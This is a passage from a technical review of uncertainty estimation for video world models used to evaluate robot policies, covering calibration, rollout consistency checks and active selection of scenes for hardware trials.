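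*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network to a single video model to avoid the extra computation of several copies. For each small part of the compressed video, the network predicts the probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. Training penalises (q − y)², where y is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability.

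The predicted probabilities were well calibrated on robot recordings, meaning that parts with 80% confidence were accurate about 80% of the time. But a network can be perfectly calibrated without showing which parts are inaccurate. If 90% of all parts are accurate, for example, it could predict 90% for every part. Confidence correlated fairly weakly with error, at −0.373 for the best of three versions and −0.172 for a more flexible one.

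Even so, in one example from those recordings, the network marks a carrot that appears from nowhere as uncertain. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real attempts with unfamiliar lighting, objects, clutter, backgrounds or grippers. In the examples they show, the network's confidence drops as the arm approaches an unfamiliar background object and as the video degrades under new lighting. However, the network's calibration guarantee holds only for data like the training data, and the test measured errors in the video, not wrong verdicts on the task. *MEND* (2026) detects errors in a model's compressed predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80, but that score doesn't measure wrong verdicts on the task either.

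Tseng and colleagues check rollouts for consistency by running their model in reverse to estimate the robot's actions from the generated video. If the estimates differ too much from the policy's actual commands, the program stops the rollout. This check stopped about 5% of rollouts and raised the correlation with real success rates from 0.871 to 0.929. A stricter threshold stopped 10%, but on the familiar task the correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.941, apparently because it stopped rollouts that would have succeeded.

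The check mainly detects an arm that has stopped following its commands. If the arm moves correctly but a block sticks to the gripper even though the gripper missed it, the reverse model can still recover most of the commands from the arm's motion, so the false success may pass the check.

### Why repeated rollouts can agree on a false success

One way to measure uncertainty with less compute is to run one model several times with different random noise. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) treats these samples as an ensemble and uses their variance as the uncertainty. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, use a similar method for text-to-video models. They write ten versions of a prompt, each more specific than the original, and generate ten videos from each version. This separates the vagueness of the prompt from variation in the model's output.

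Rollouts from a world model are all sampled from the same learned probabilities, so they can repeat the same mistake. Suppose an edge grasp really works 10% of the time, but the model gives it a 98% chance of success because its training data contains few failures. Ten rollouts will then all show success about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Their agreement shows only that the model assigns success a high probability. Disagreement does not prove that the model is wrong either, because a grasp that works half the time should produce mixed results even in a perfect model.

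*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues that a single model's confidence scores cannot measure uncertainty about the function it has learned. Different functions may fit the same data, so comparing separately trained copies can reveal some of that uncertainty, though the copies can still share an error. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also warns that generative models can be confident far from their training data.

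### Choosing scenes for hardware trials

An imperfect uncertainty estimate can still help decide which scenes to test on the robot. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives each scene i a probability πᵢ of a real trial, with higher probabilities where the model is less certain. The estimate is then

(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)]

where ξᵢ is 1 if scene i gets a real trial and 0 otherwise. Dividing by πᵢ prevents the deliberately chosen scenes from counting too much. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the chance that model and robot disagree, following a rule in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026).

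Suppose the uncertainty estimate flags 250 of 1,000 scenes. The model and hardware verdicts disagree in 45% of the flagged scenes and 5% of the others, or 15% overall. The square roots of the two groups' disagreement rates differ by a factor of three, so each flagged scene gets a 1 in 10 chance of a real trial and each other scene gets a 1 in 30 chance. That gives about 25 trials in each group. Together, these 50 trials give about the same precision as 100 ordinary ones, compared with about 80 if the tester picks scenes at random.

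The weights are essential. If the model overestimates by 30 points in the flagged scenes and 3.3 points in the others, the correct overall adjustment is −10 points, which gives an estimate of 62%. A plain average over the 50 trials would give −17 points and an estimate of 55%, because half of the trials come from flagged scenes.

The tester also has to keep testing scenes where the model is confident, since every rollout of such a scene may show the same false success. If the flags are unrelated to the errors, the same plan makes 50 trials worth only about 62, which is worse than choosing at random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers a safeguard against poor uncertainty estimates.

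Some real trials also take more effort than others, because changing the task can mean rearranging the table or even switching robots. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, use the trials so far to predict how each policy will do on each task, then choose the next trial by weighing the information they expect from it against the effort it takes. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a similar approach to choose camera views, table heights and object positions within a budget of 100 real trials. Neither method needs a world model, so a developer can use them even when generated rollouts rarely match the robot's.
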